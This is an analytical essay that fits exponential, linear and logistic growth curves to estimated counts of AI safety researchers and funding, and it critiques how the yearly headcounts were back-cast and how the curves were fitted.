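# Fitting growth curves to AI safety workforce and funding data

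## The question, the three curves and the terms used

AI safety is work that aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of it is technical, such as interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of neural networks to explain their outputs. The rest is mostly policy, governance and advocacy. The field is young and small, and anyone who funds it or plans a career in it has reason to ask how fast it is growing.

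Much of the evidence comes from two counts by Stephen McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 600 and 500. Both counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each work 20 hours a week count as one. Official statisticians apply the same idea to hours actually spent on research. In Statistics Poland's *Full-time equivalents (FTE)*, a half-time employee who spends half of that time on research counts as 0.25 FTE.

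The field has clearly grown, but the shape of that growth is disputed. For the 2025 analysis, McAleese plotted yearly totals from 2010 onwards and fitted an exponential curve to the technical staff and a straight line to the non-technical staff. A reader commented that the technical charts looked more like an S-curve. Each chart has only sixteen yearly points, and the three curves give very different forecasts. An exponential keeps doubling, a straight line adds the same number of people every year, and an S-curve levels off.

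### Why anyone asks

The growth rate matters partly because of an argument over when transformative AI should arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explained that readers confuse this with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. "Timelines" are estimates of how long either will take to arrive.

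Some people worried about AI want it sooner. Their argument concerns the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Writers place the endpoints differently. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

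Part of the reasoning concerns hardware overhang, which is available computing power that nobody yet uses for AI and that could allow a sudden jump in capability once somebody does. If chips accumulate while AI development is delayed, the eventual takeoff may be more abrupt, so building AI earlier would make it more gradual. Researchers use several different definitions of the term, according to *Taboo “compute overhang”*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it only for the case where the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does.

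How much safety that trade gives up depends partly on how the safety field grows. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) is an attempt to make the strongest case for the trade, by two writers who did not fully accept it. It says the case holds only if the safety gained from a slower takeoff exceeds the safety lost by having less time overall. If transformative AI comes a year earlier, the safety field loses the last year of work before it arrives, which in a growing field is the year with the most people. How many more people that year would have had than the current year depends on the growth curve.

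*Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) uses the growth rate in this argument, giving the need for time to build the field as one reason to slow down. It cites growth of 28% a year, the rate McAleese fitted in 2022 to the number of technical researchers since 2000. The author thought the number settled little by itself. It does not show how useful the new people would be, or whether they are arriving mostly because AGI looks close.

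The question has since become part of decisions about where to put money and effort. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) counts compounding growth in people and money among the advantages of longer timelines. It gives 10–25% a year as the historical range for the effective altruism community, a movement that has long funded AI safety work. A single year may also be a large part of the time left before transformative AI. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher, a system that could set its own research questions, by March 2028. That was only eighteen months away, though an automated researcher need not amount to transformative AI.

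### The three curves

$N(t)$ is the number of FTEs at time $t$, where $t$ is measured in years. The key quantity is the percentage growth rate, which is the number of FTEs the field adds per year divided by the number it already has.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year:

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{gt}$$

Here $N_0$ is the size of the field at the start and $g$ is the growth rate. The slope of the curve at time $t$ is $g N_0 e^{gt}$, which is $g$ times the current size, so the field's growth relative to its size is always $g$. A field grows like this when its intake is proportional to its current size. Forethought expects compounding for this kind of reason, because researchers mentor new researchers, and money spent on recruitment or fundraising brings in more people and money.

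Linear growth is growth by a constant number:

$$N(t) = a + bt$$

In linear growth, the field starts with $a$ people and adds $b$ every year. Its percentage growth rate after $t$ years is $b/(a+bt)$, which falls towards zero as the field grows. A field of 100 that adds 50 people a year grows by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. By the time it has 500 people, it is growing by 10%. A fixed number of training places each year would produce this pattern if nobody left the field. McAleese attached a rate of about 30% a year to the line for non-technical staff, but a straight line has no single percentage growth rate, so that figure must be an average over some period or the rate at one point on the line.

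The S-curve in its standard form is the logistic curve:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-m)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the date at which the field reaches half of it, and $r$ is the growth rate at the very beginning, when the ceiling is too far off to matter. Differentiating and dividing by $N$ gives a percentage growth rate of

$$r\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

or $r$ times the share of the ceiling that is still empty. At a tenth of the ceiling the field grows at 90% of its original rate, at half the ceiling it grows at half that rate, and near the top it hardly grows at all. For AI safety the ceiling might be the money available, or the supply of people able to do the work.

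A logistic curve can look like either of the other two. While $N$ is far below $K$, the formula reduces to roughly $Ke^{r(t-m)}$, which is an exponential. Around the midpoint, the curve is nearly straight and adds about $rK/4$ people a year. So technical and non-technical staff could both be on S-curves, with one looking exponential and the other linear because they are at different points along them. The logistic also has three adjustable numbers where the others have two, and with a high enough ceiling it can match an exponential as closely as one likes, so a good logistic fit is weak evidence that a ceiling exists.

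An exponential, a straight line and a logistic curve can all pass exactly through McAleese's round totals for technical staff, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The logistic curve requires choosing a ceiling, and the one below uses an arbitrary 1,000. The table gives the FTEs on each curve, with growth over the following year in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Straight line | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
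|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 (26%) | 300 (33%) | 300 (31%) |
| 2024 | 476 (26%) | 500 (20%) | 497 (21%) |
| 2025 | 600 (26%) | 600 (17%) | 600 (16%) |
| 2028 | 1,200 (26%) | 900 (11%) | 840 (6%) |
| 2031 | 2,400 (26%) | 1,200 (8%) | 948 (2%) |

In 2024 the three curves are within 24 people of one another. McAleese's 2022 estimate of the number of technical researchers ranged from 99 to 558, so nobody could distinguish the curves over such a short period using headcounts this uncertain. By 2031 the highest figure is two and a half times the lowest. The later rows are arithmetic, not forecasts, but anyone estimating the value of a year of future safety work has to assume one of these curves or something similar.

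### From a growth rate to a doubling time

People often express exponential growth as a doubling time, because "doubles every three years" is easier to picture than a percentage. If $T$ is the doubling time, then the field at time $t+T$ is twice as large as at time $t$:

$$N_0 e^{g(t+T)} = 2N_0 e^{gt}$$

Cancelling $N_0 e^{gt}$ from both sides leaves $e^{gT} = 2$, and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}$$

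Both the starting size and the date have dropped out, which is why an exponential has one doubling time for its whole length.

The $g$ in the formula is a continuous rate, whereas published growth figures usually give the increase from one year to the next. A field that grows by a fraction $p$ each year multiplies its size by $1+p$, so $e^g = 1+p$ and $g = \ln(1+p)$. McAleese's 2025 rate for technical staff, 21% a year, gives $g = \ln 1.21 = 0.191$ and a doubling time of about 3.6 years. The 2022 rate of 28% gives $g = \ln 1.28 = 0.247$ and a doubling time of about 2.8 years. Over a decade, the slower rate multiplies the field by 6.7 and the faster one by 11.8. Forethought's range for the effective altruism community is wider, with doubling times from about 3.1 years at 25% to 7.3 years at 10%.

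Putting 0.21 and 0.28 into the formula without converting them gives doubling times of 3.3 and 2.5 years, which would be correct if McAleese's percentages were fitted values of $g$. The wording of both posts ("annual growth rate", "per year") suggests ordinary yearly increases instead, though the published projections do not quite settle it. McAleese's 2022 model projected growth from about 200 technical researchers that year to 1,000 by 2028. A yearly increase of 28% would take 200 to about 880 by then, and a continuous rate of 0.28 would take it to about 1,070. Since the starting figure is rounded, the model could have used either.

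The other two curves have no fixed doubling time. On the straight line in the table, the field takes three years to grow from 300 to 600, six more to reach 1,200, and another twelve to reach 2,400. On the logistic curve, it doubles once from 300 and never again, because past the halfway mark another doubling would exceed the ceiling. Quoting a doubling time of 3.6 years therefore assumes that the exponential is the right curve. It also assumes that the yearly totals behind the fit are sound, and McAleese had to infer most of them from present-day staff numbers and the dates organisations opened.

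## How yearly headcounts are built from a list of organisations

The yearly totals come from lists of organisations working on AI safety. McAleese recorded when each organisation started and how many FTEs it had at the time of the count, then made an assumption about its size in between. That assumption changed between the 2022 and 2025 counts, and it affects the totals for the early years more than any correction to the lists does.

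### The two lists

For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese used web pages naming an organisation's researchers where possible. Otherwise, McAleese asked staff, counted the people named on its publications, or used LinkedIn. The technical list had 21 named groups and a row called "Other", which held 80 people such as independent researchers and students. Most of the comments on the post were about which group people belonged in. One commenter pointed out that McAleese had counted many authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, twice, because they also appeared under their employers. McAleese then looked up each recent author by hand.

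Every row had a low, a central and a high figure. The central figures add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers. The published ranges, 99 to 558 technical and 41 to 203 non-technical, are the sums of all the low figures and all the high ones, so the ends are the totals if every central figure was too high or every one was too low. If the errors in the technical rows were independent, the range would be about 200 to 375. They probably aren't fully independent, because someone who defines AI safety too narrowly will undercount in every row. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list, and McAleese thought there probably were some.

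For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, to find organisations, and then visited their websites. McAleese estimated each organisation's size from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, but told a reader that the final figure was "an intuitive guess". The 2025 tables have no ranges and no "Other" row, though two individual researchers have their own rows. The 2022 technical count of 277 would have been 197 without its "Other" row, so comparing 277 with the 2025 count of 604 understates how much the named groups grew.

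The published totals for 2025 are slightly inconsistent. The text gives 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active. The table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows cover 69 organisations and add up to 629. The 645 may be left over from an earlier version, since a reader had noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, and McAleese promised to delete one of the rows. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table gives 45 and 489, which matches the sum of its rows. These differences are small compared with the guesswork in each row. The calculations below use the rows.

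### Two rules for filling in the past

The 2022 post assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from its founding to its current size. The 2025 post assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it is now. In symbols, take an organisation that started in year $f$ and has $S$ FTEs in 2025. Its size in an earlier year $t$ is

$$1 + (S-1)\,\frac{t-f}{2025-f}$$

under linear growth, and simply $S$ under constant size. Before year $f$ it is zero either way.

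Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 technical safety FTEs in the 2025 table. Assuming constant size gives it 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010 to 2025. Assuming linear growth gives it 1 in 2010, about 11 in 2015, 20 in 2020 and 30 in 2025.

(The formula follows McAleese's later description of the old rule, in which an organisation starts with one FTE. The 2022 post has it starting from zero, which would make the 2015 total below 22 instead of 25.)

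Applying both rules to every row of the 2025 technical table gives the two series below. The second column has estimates that people made directly, without back-casting.

| Year | Direct estimate | Linear growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | none | 9 | 50 |
| 2015 | at most 30 | 25 | 56 |
| 2017 | about 30 | 43 | 110 |
| 2020 | about 50 | 80 | 154 |
| 2021 | under 100 | 104 | 264 |
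| 2022 | 100 to 300 | 158 | 386 |
| 2023 | none | 245 | 522 |
| 2024 | none | 400 | 605 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |

Both series end at 604 because they use the same present-day sizes, but in 2010 the constant-size series is more than five times as large as the other. A growth rate fitted to the constant-size series starts from a field of 50 people, including 30 Google DeepMind staff, most of whom cannot have been there at the time.

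The rules also give different changes in headcount between 2024 and 2025, neither of which was observed. With constant size, the total barely changes, because the five organisations that opened in 2025 have 24 FTEs and the three that closed in 2024 had 25. (Removing the closed organisations a year earlier makes the 2024 figure 580.) With linear growth, the field gains about 200 people. Much of this gain comes from young organisations, which the formula assumes reached full size very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has 50 technical FTEs and a founding year of 2023, so the linear rule adds about 25 people there in 2025.

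Inaccurate founding dates and missing organisations also distort the yearly counts. A company's founding year is not the year it first hired anyone to work on safety, and McAleese had used 2012 for DeepMind in the earlier list. The 2025 table dates ACS, a Prague research group, to 2023, but the 2022 list already included it with two researchers. An organisation that opened in 2016 and shut in 2020 will be missing from a list compiled in 2025 unless the compiler looks for it, and all three closures in the table date from 2024. Encultured AI, a small company on the 2022 list, is missing from the 2025 one. Such omissions lower the counts for earlier years, which offsets some of the inflation from assuming constant sizes, but probably not much of it.

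### Checking the back-casts

The first complaint about the 2025 series came from a reader who remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, while McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to the constant-size rule, citing Google DeepMind as an example. Assuming linear growth instead gives 25, which fits the reader's memory, though one person's memory of a decade ago is weak evidence.

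McAleese collected the other direct estimates in the 2022 post. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2022 that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017, so the 2017 figure is also a recollection. Two forum posts from 2022 gave estimates, one of 100 to 200 people and the other of about 150.

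80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working on existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. The estimate drew on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. A commenter checked AI Watch and found that several well-known researchers and at least four organisations were missing. Todd said in the comments that the earlier estimate of 100 was an off-the-cuff guess that missed the latest year of growth. Todd's newer estimate was 300 technical researchers, more likely too high than too low.

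So informed people writing in the same year differed by a factor of three, which is a serious problem for anyone joining these snapshots into a time series. The field slightly more than tripled from 2017 to 2022 if both figures are Todd's (30 and 100), but grew ninefold if the 2022 figure is McAleese's 277. Most of that difference in growth comes from who did the counting.

Even so, the constant-size series looks too high for the 2010s. It is nearly four times Todd's figure for 2017 and three times Vox's for 2020. The linear-growth series is also higher than both, but only by 40 to 60%, which a longer list of organisations could explain. For instance, the 2025 table includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs and a founding year of 2018, but the 2022 list does not.

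For 2022 there is a better test, because McAleese recorded sizes organisation by organisation that year. Eighteen technical organisations appear by name on both lists and have founding years no later than 2022 in the newer one (which leaves out ACS, dated there to 2023):

| The 18 technical organisations | FTEs in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Counted by McAleese in 2022 | 190 |
| Back-cast with linear growth | 105 |
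| Back-cast with constant size | 235 |

Assuming constant size works better here. It gives an estimate that is 24% too high, while assuming linear growth gives one that is 45% too low. All of the excess comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose safety staff grew from 15 to 40, and Apart Research, which grew from 4 to 30. The other sixteen organisations had a combined 171 FTEs in 2022 and 165 in 2025.

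The linear rule fails because new organisations often hire quickly. Conjecture, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research each had about ten researchers in the year they started, but the formula gives each of them one. McAleese had already told the reader, when replying about 2015, that a linear model would be wrong for organisations that grow fast and then level off. Some organisations also shrink, which neither rule allows. OpenAI had 20 people in the 2022 list and 15 in the 2025 list, and in between it set up and dissolved a "Superalignment" team of about 20.

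On this evidence, the constant-size figures are acceptable from about 2022 onwards but far too high before 2020. The linear figures are plausible for the 2010s but too low for recent years. A better series could use recorded sizes where they exist and assume slow growth for old companies like DeepMind. McAleese's published fit uses constant sizes throughout.

The non-technical series is less reliable. Assuming constant size gives 294 non-technical FTEs in 2022, but McAleese counted 86 that year. The twelve organisations on both lists have 76 FTEs in the 2022 count and 166 in the back-cast. Most of the remaining gap comes from organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese hadn't listed, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society in general. The definition of the field seems to have widened between the two counts. Comparing the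 two counts therefore shows non-technical staff growing almost sixfold from 2022 to 2025, while the back-cast shows growth of about two thirds.

A cruder measure avoids this problem. McAleese found 45 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, using the same search each time. That is evidence of rapid growth, but researchers choose their own tags, so some of those counted in 2025 may have been doing the same work in 2022 under another label.

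### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research centre, objected that the 2025 count covers only people working at AI safety organisations, while much safety research happens in university groups that don't describe themselves that way. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. The 2025 count would leave this person out, whereas a true FTE count would include the fraction of their time spent on alignment.

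The same researcher said that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese asked for names to add. The table now has one technical group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. It also lists CHAI with 10 FTEs, though the researcher's estimate was 18.

Safety staff at the large AI companies are harder to count, because outsiders can't see the staff lists. The 2025 table has 30 technical safety FTEs at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team was above 40, and another was surprised that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. McAleese had inferred the figures partly from published research agendas and papers, counting only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese conceded that the figures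 could be too low, since these companies had been growing fast and many other staff might work on safety some of the time.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson in Mint, reported a later, much higher count. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai had identified 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. McAleese's two tables together have 105 people at these companies, and none at xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and used a broad definition that included people who keep the systems secure or protect users' mental health, participants in bug bounty schemes, and fellows on temporary contracts. Many of these people would fall outside McAleese's definition, which is about existential risk. The three companies that replied said Glass.ai's numbers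 were too low, but wouldn't supply better ones. McAleese's figures for the labs are therefore probably too low. If Anthropic's 119 were all doing technical safety work in McAleese's sense, the technical total for 2025 would rise by 13%.

Overcounts are mostly in the non-technical table, which lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that also covers the ethics and history of AI. Someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, and expected similar overcounts at other broad institutes. McAleese replied that each figure was already a guess at the relevant fraction of staff, and offered to lower this one.

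The same argument had already come up in 2022, when commenters persuaded McAleese to cut the Leverhulme Centre's headcount from 10 to 4. One of them also said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under 10 people focused on safety, but McAleese left its headcount at 10, and the 2025 table lists 20.

The Leverhulme Centre employee also couldn't see why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not the other leading AI companies. McAleese promised to add more. The table now includes OpenAI, with 10 FTEs, but still doesn't include Anthropic or xAI.

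Under the constant-size rule, correcting an organisation's present-day headcount also changes its headcount in earlier years, and the effect on estimated growth depends on the organisation's age. Raising Google DeepMind's headcount from 30 to 40 would add 10 people to every year since 2010. This would raise the 2010 total by 20% and the 2025 total by less than 2%, so the field would appear to have grown more slowly. Adding 10 people to an organisation that opened in 2024 would make growth look faster.

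### Do the upward revisions imply a present undercount?

One reader of the 2025 post noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up. For 2016, the old series had fewer than 50 technical researchers and the new one had more than 100. The reader proposed that each new list includes some people who had already been working on safety for years but were missing from earlier lists. If so, the current list would also be missing people. Extrapolating from the past revisions, the reader suggested that the present undercount was 50–100%, which would put the real number of technical FTEs in 2025 between about 900 and 1,200.

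McAleese answered that the new list did include more organisations, but that the change of rule had also raised the early figures. In the published tables, the change of rule accounts for the entire upward revision for 2016. The 2022 list gives about 25 researchers for that year under the old linear rule. Under the constant-size rule, the same list gives 110 and the 2025 list gives 108.

The discovery of new groups does affect the count for 2022. The constant-size series has 386 technical FTEs that year, 109 more than the original count. Using later sizes for the eighteen organisations compared above accounts for 45 of the extra FTEs. The other 64, or 23% of the original count, are the net effect of a longer list. If the 2025 count were short by the same proportion, the true technical total would be about 740, well below the reader's range.

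The reader could still be right about the size of the undercount, since the gaps in academia, China and the AI companies are real and might add up to several hundred people. But the revisions add little support for this, because most of their pattern came from a modelling choice.

An undercount doesn't necessarily distort the growth rate. If McAleese missed the same share of the field every year, all the totals would be too low by the same factor and the doubling time would be unaffected. If people take a few years to get noticed, though, the latest totals are the most incomplete and recent growth was faster than it looks.

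### Estimates for 2026

There doesn't appear to be an organisation-by-organisation recount for 2026. The most prominent newer figures come from 80,000 Hours, and they are much rougher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites McAleese's 1,100 as a possible undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people now focus on the most important risks from AGI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of around 1,000, but for a narrower group, the people working on AI alignment and control. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

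80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives three headcounts: about 300 people in 2022, 1,100 in the 2025 analysis, and a few thousand now. The last figure can't serve as the next point on McAleese's curve because it counts a broader group. Using it that way would imply that the field had at least doubled in about a year. The figure covers people working on major AI risks of any kind, and 80,000 Hours notes that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. It also includes people outside the organisations McAleese listed, many of whom may have been doing this work in 2025 or earlier. It is still useful as a guess at the field's size under a generous definition.

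## Fitting exponential and straight-line curves to the headcount

McAleese has published four exponential growth rates for technical AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave 14% a year for organisations and 28% for researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave 24% for organisations and 21% for FTEs. For the non-technical field, McAleese fitted straight lines to organisations and FTEs, and described both as growing by approximately 30% a year.

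The drop from 28% to 21% may reflect a change in method between the two posts rather than a slowdown. The 2022 series starts in 2000 and uses the linear back-casting rule, while the 2025 series starts in 2010 and uses constant sizes. Under the old rule, the 2025 list grows from 9 FTEs in 2010 to 604 in 2025, or about 32% a year.

Fitting a curve means adjusting the numbers in its formula until it passes as close as possible to the yearly totals. Closeness can be measured in more than one way, and the choice of measure changes the fitted growth rate for non-technical staff from 21% to 33%.

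### Two ways to fit an exponential

The usual method is least squares. For each year, take the gap between the total and the curve, square it, and add up the squares. The best curve is the one with the smallest sum. For an exponential fitted to the raw totals $N_t$, the sum is

$$\sum_t \left(N_t - N_0e^{gt}\right)^2$$

and a computer has to search for the best $N_0$ and $g$. The alternative, log-linear regression, takes logarithms first. An exponential then becomes a straight line with slope $g$, and the sum is

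$$\sum_t \left(\ln N_t - \ln N_0 - gt\right)^2$$

The raw fit gives far more weight to large totals. A 10% miss is 60 people in 2025, when the technical total is 604, but only 5 in 2010, when it is 50. Squaring makes the 2025 miss count nearly 150 times as much. On the log scale, the two misses count equally because they are the same percentage.

The methods also make different assumptions about errors. Least squares on the raw totals assumes that errors are typically the same size every year, so a miscount of 40 people is as likely in 2010 as in 2025. Log-linear regression assumes that errors are typically the same percentage of the curve's value every year.

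The second assumption is often better for things that grow. In *The Allometry of Coarse Root Biomass*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2013) dug up 159 trees in east China and fitted curves relating trunk diameter to root weight, using both raw and log values. The raw fit followed the biggest trees and badly overestimated the root weight of small ones. On 107 trees from a Malaysian forest, the raw fit underestimated total root weight by 48%, while the log fit came within 9%.

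Lai and colleagues had weighed the roots of every tree, but nobody measured the small early values in the headcount series. Log-linear regression also gives the inflated 2010 total as much weight as any other. So neither assumption suits back-cast data very well.

### Reproducing the 21%

With every organisation held at its 2025 size, the technical totals from 2010 to 2025 are 50, 51, 51, 51, 56, 56, 108, 110, 134, 134, 154, 264, 386, 522, 605 and 604. The slope of a log-linear regression is

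$$g = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\ln N_t}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ is the middle of the period, 2017.5. The top of the fraction comes to 65.04 and the bottom to 340, so $g = 0.191$. Converting to a yearly increase gives $e^{0.191} - 1$, or 21%, which is McAleese's figure. The same calculation on the number of active organisations gives 24%, also as published. Fitting the FTEs by raw least squares gives 25% instead, and shortens the doubling time from 3.6 years to 3.1. So McAleese's rates are almost certainly log-linear ones.

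The log-linear curve runs from 32 FTEs in 2010 to 570 in 2025. It misses some years by a wide margin, giving 219 for 2020, when the series has 154, and 389 for 2023, when the series has 522. It is also slightly too low throughout. *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry* (Packard, 2024) points out that a curve fitted to logarithms predicts the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary average. The standard correction would raise the technical curve by about 3%.

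People often judge a fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. The log-linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.93, and a straight line through the raw totals has 0.78. The gap of 0.15 doesn't show that the exponential fits better, because the log-linear value is a share of the variation in $\ln N$ and the straight-line value is a share of the variation in $N$. Going from 50 to 100 counts as much as going from 300 to 600 in $\ln N$, but far less in $N$.

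The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared useless?* makes this point with simulated data and notes that taking logs usually raises $R^2$. It also fits a straight line to points that follow a steep curve and gets an $R^2$ of 0.85, even though the model is completely wrong.

For a fair comparison, we can convert the log-linear curve back to headcounts and measure its errors against the raw totals. Its $R^2$ is then 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the exponential fitted directly to those totals. The direct fit must score at least as high because it minimises squared error on the raw totals. Both exponentials fit better than the straight line, which has an $R^2$ of 0.78, so McAleese was right to prefer an exponential for the technical series.

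### The straight line for non-technical staff

The non-technical totals, built the same way, are 10, 10, 13, 18, 49, 49, 84, 114, 182, 212, 227, 253, 294, 382, 478 and 489. The best straight line rises by 33 FTEs a year and has an $R^2$ of 0.92, which is consistent with McAleese's remark that a linear model describes the data well.

However, the straight line describes the early years poorly, giving −70 people in 2010 and staying below zero until 2012. Its percentage growth rate then falls every year, reaching 30% in mid-2015. By 2025, the annual increase is 7.8% of the line's own value, or 6.8% of the 489 people in the table.

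So "approximately 30%" cannot be the straight line's future growth rate. It most likely comes from the average compound rate between the first and last totals, which is 29.6% a year for FTEs (from 10 to 489 in fifteen years) and 28.9% for organisations (from 1 to 45). Log-linear regression gives similar rates, 33% for FTEs and 29% for organisations. Either way, the figure is an exponential growth rate, so projecting the field forward at 30% a year means using an exponential curve instead of the straight line.

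The table shows how much this matters by 2030. All six projections come from the yearly totals above.

| Curve fitted to 2010–2025 | Technical growth | Technical FTEs in 2030 | Non-technical growth | Non-technical FTEs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 38 people a year | 680 | 33 people a year | 590 |
| Exponential, fitted to logs | 21% a year | 1,480 | 33% a year | 3,250 |
| Exponential, fitted to raw totals | 25% a year | 2,060 | 21% a year | 1,380 |

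The figure of 3,250 is hard to believe because the exponential curve that produces it gives 785 people for 2025, 60% more than the 489 in the table. Growth of 33% a year from 489 would give about 2,000 people in 2030, still more than three times the straight-line projection.

Which half of the field is growing faster also depends on how the exponential is fitted. Fitting to the logs gives growth rates of 33% for non-technical staff and 21% for technical staff, while fitting to the raw totals gives 21% for non-technical staff and 25% for technical staff. The log fit for non-technical staff depends heavily on 2010 and 2011, when the only people in that series are the ten policy staff McAleese lists at DeepMind.

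In the back-cast totals, non-technical staff grew by 66% from 2022 to 2025 and technical staff by 56%, a small gap given the quality of the data. One commenter on the 2025 post thought instead that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even over those three years.

### Comparing curves on one scale

$R^2$ is a poor referee even when every curve is on the same scale. *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* reports simulations in which much worse models often changed it only in the third or fourth decimal place. The simulations favoured information criteria, which start from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the fitted model, and subtract credit for every adjustable number. For short series the usual choice is AICc, the small-sample version of Akaike's information criterion. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university,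 give it as

$$\mathrm{AICc} = -2\ln L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, $k$ the number of fitted parameters and $n$ the number of data points. Lower values are better. A line and an exponential each have three parameters, the two in the formula plus the size of the errors, so with sixteen yearly totals the penalty for each is 8. A logistic curve has four parameters and a penalty of 11.6, so it must fit noticeably better to get a lower value.

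AICc can also compare the two assumptions about errors, as long as every likelihood is for the headcount itself. A log-linear fit gives a likelihood for $\ln N$, and converting it adds $2\sum \ln N_t$ to the first term of AICc. Lai and colleagues made this kind of comparison on their tree data and found overwhelming support for proportional errors. The table below shows the results for the two headcount series, where each figure is the difference in AICc from the best model in its column.

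| Model | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, proportional errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, constant-size errors | 7.6 | 0 |
| Straight line, proportional errors | 22 | 22 |
| Straight line, constant-size errors | 34 | 15 |

Lai and colleagues treated a difference of 2 or less as a tie, while Packard kept any model within about 7 or 8 points of the best. By either standard, both straight lines fit worse than the best model in both columns. McAleese's line for non-technical staff fits well, but an exponential growing at 21% a year fits the same totals better, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 on the raw scale against the line's 0.92.

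The straight line is below the actual headcount in the first three years, above it for the next ten, and below it again in the last three. Random errors would change sign more often. Fitting a straight line to data that curve upwards produces this pattern.

For non-technical staff, AICc does not show which of the two error assumptions is better, so it does not settle whether headcount grew by 33% a year (doubling every 2.4 years) or 21% a year (doubling every 3.7 years).

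This kind of ambiguity is common even in much better data. Packard fitted a straight line and a curve to the claw and body weights of 51 fiddler crabs, and the two fit almost equally well. Packard thought any choice between them would rest on a subjective reading of the graph.

### Why running totals look so smooth

The AICc differences above overstate the evidence for one curve over the other, because the formula assumes that each year's error is independent of the others. Each total is roughly the previous year's total plus the staff of organisations that opened, minus the staff of any that closed, so mistakes carry over from year to year. For example, if Google DeepMind hired its first safety researcher in 2016 rather than 2010, six consecutive totals are 30 people too high. If an organisation is missing from the list, every total from its founding onwards is too low. The sixteen totals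 therefore provide much less evidence than sixteen independent observations would.

Epidemiologists run into this problem when they fit a curve to an outbreak's cumulative cases instead of its new cases each week, which are the right data to use. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted a standard model to both kinds of data. Estimates of how fast the disease spread were fairly accurate on average with both, but the 99% confidence intervals from cumulative data contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

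The same overconfidence appeared in published work on the 2014 Ebola epidemic. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared estimates of the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak. The typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts than in models that didn't.

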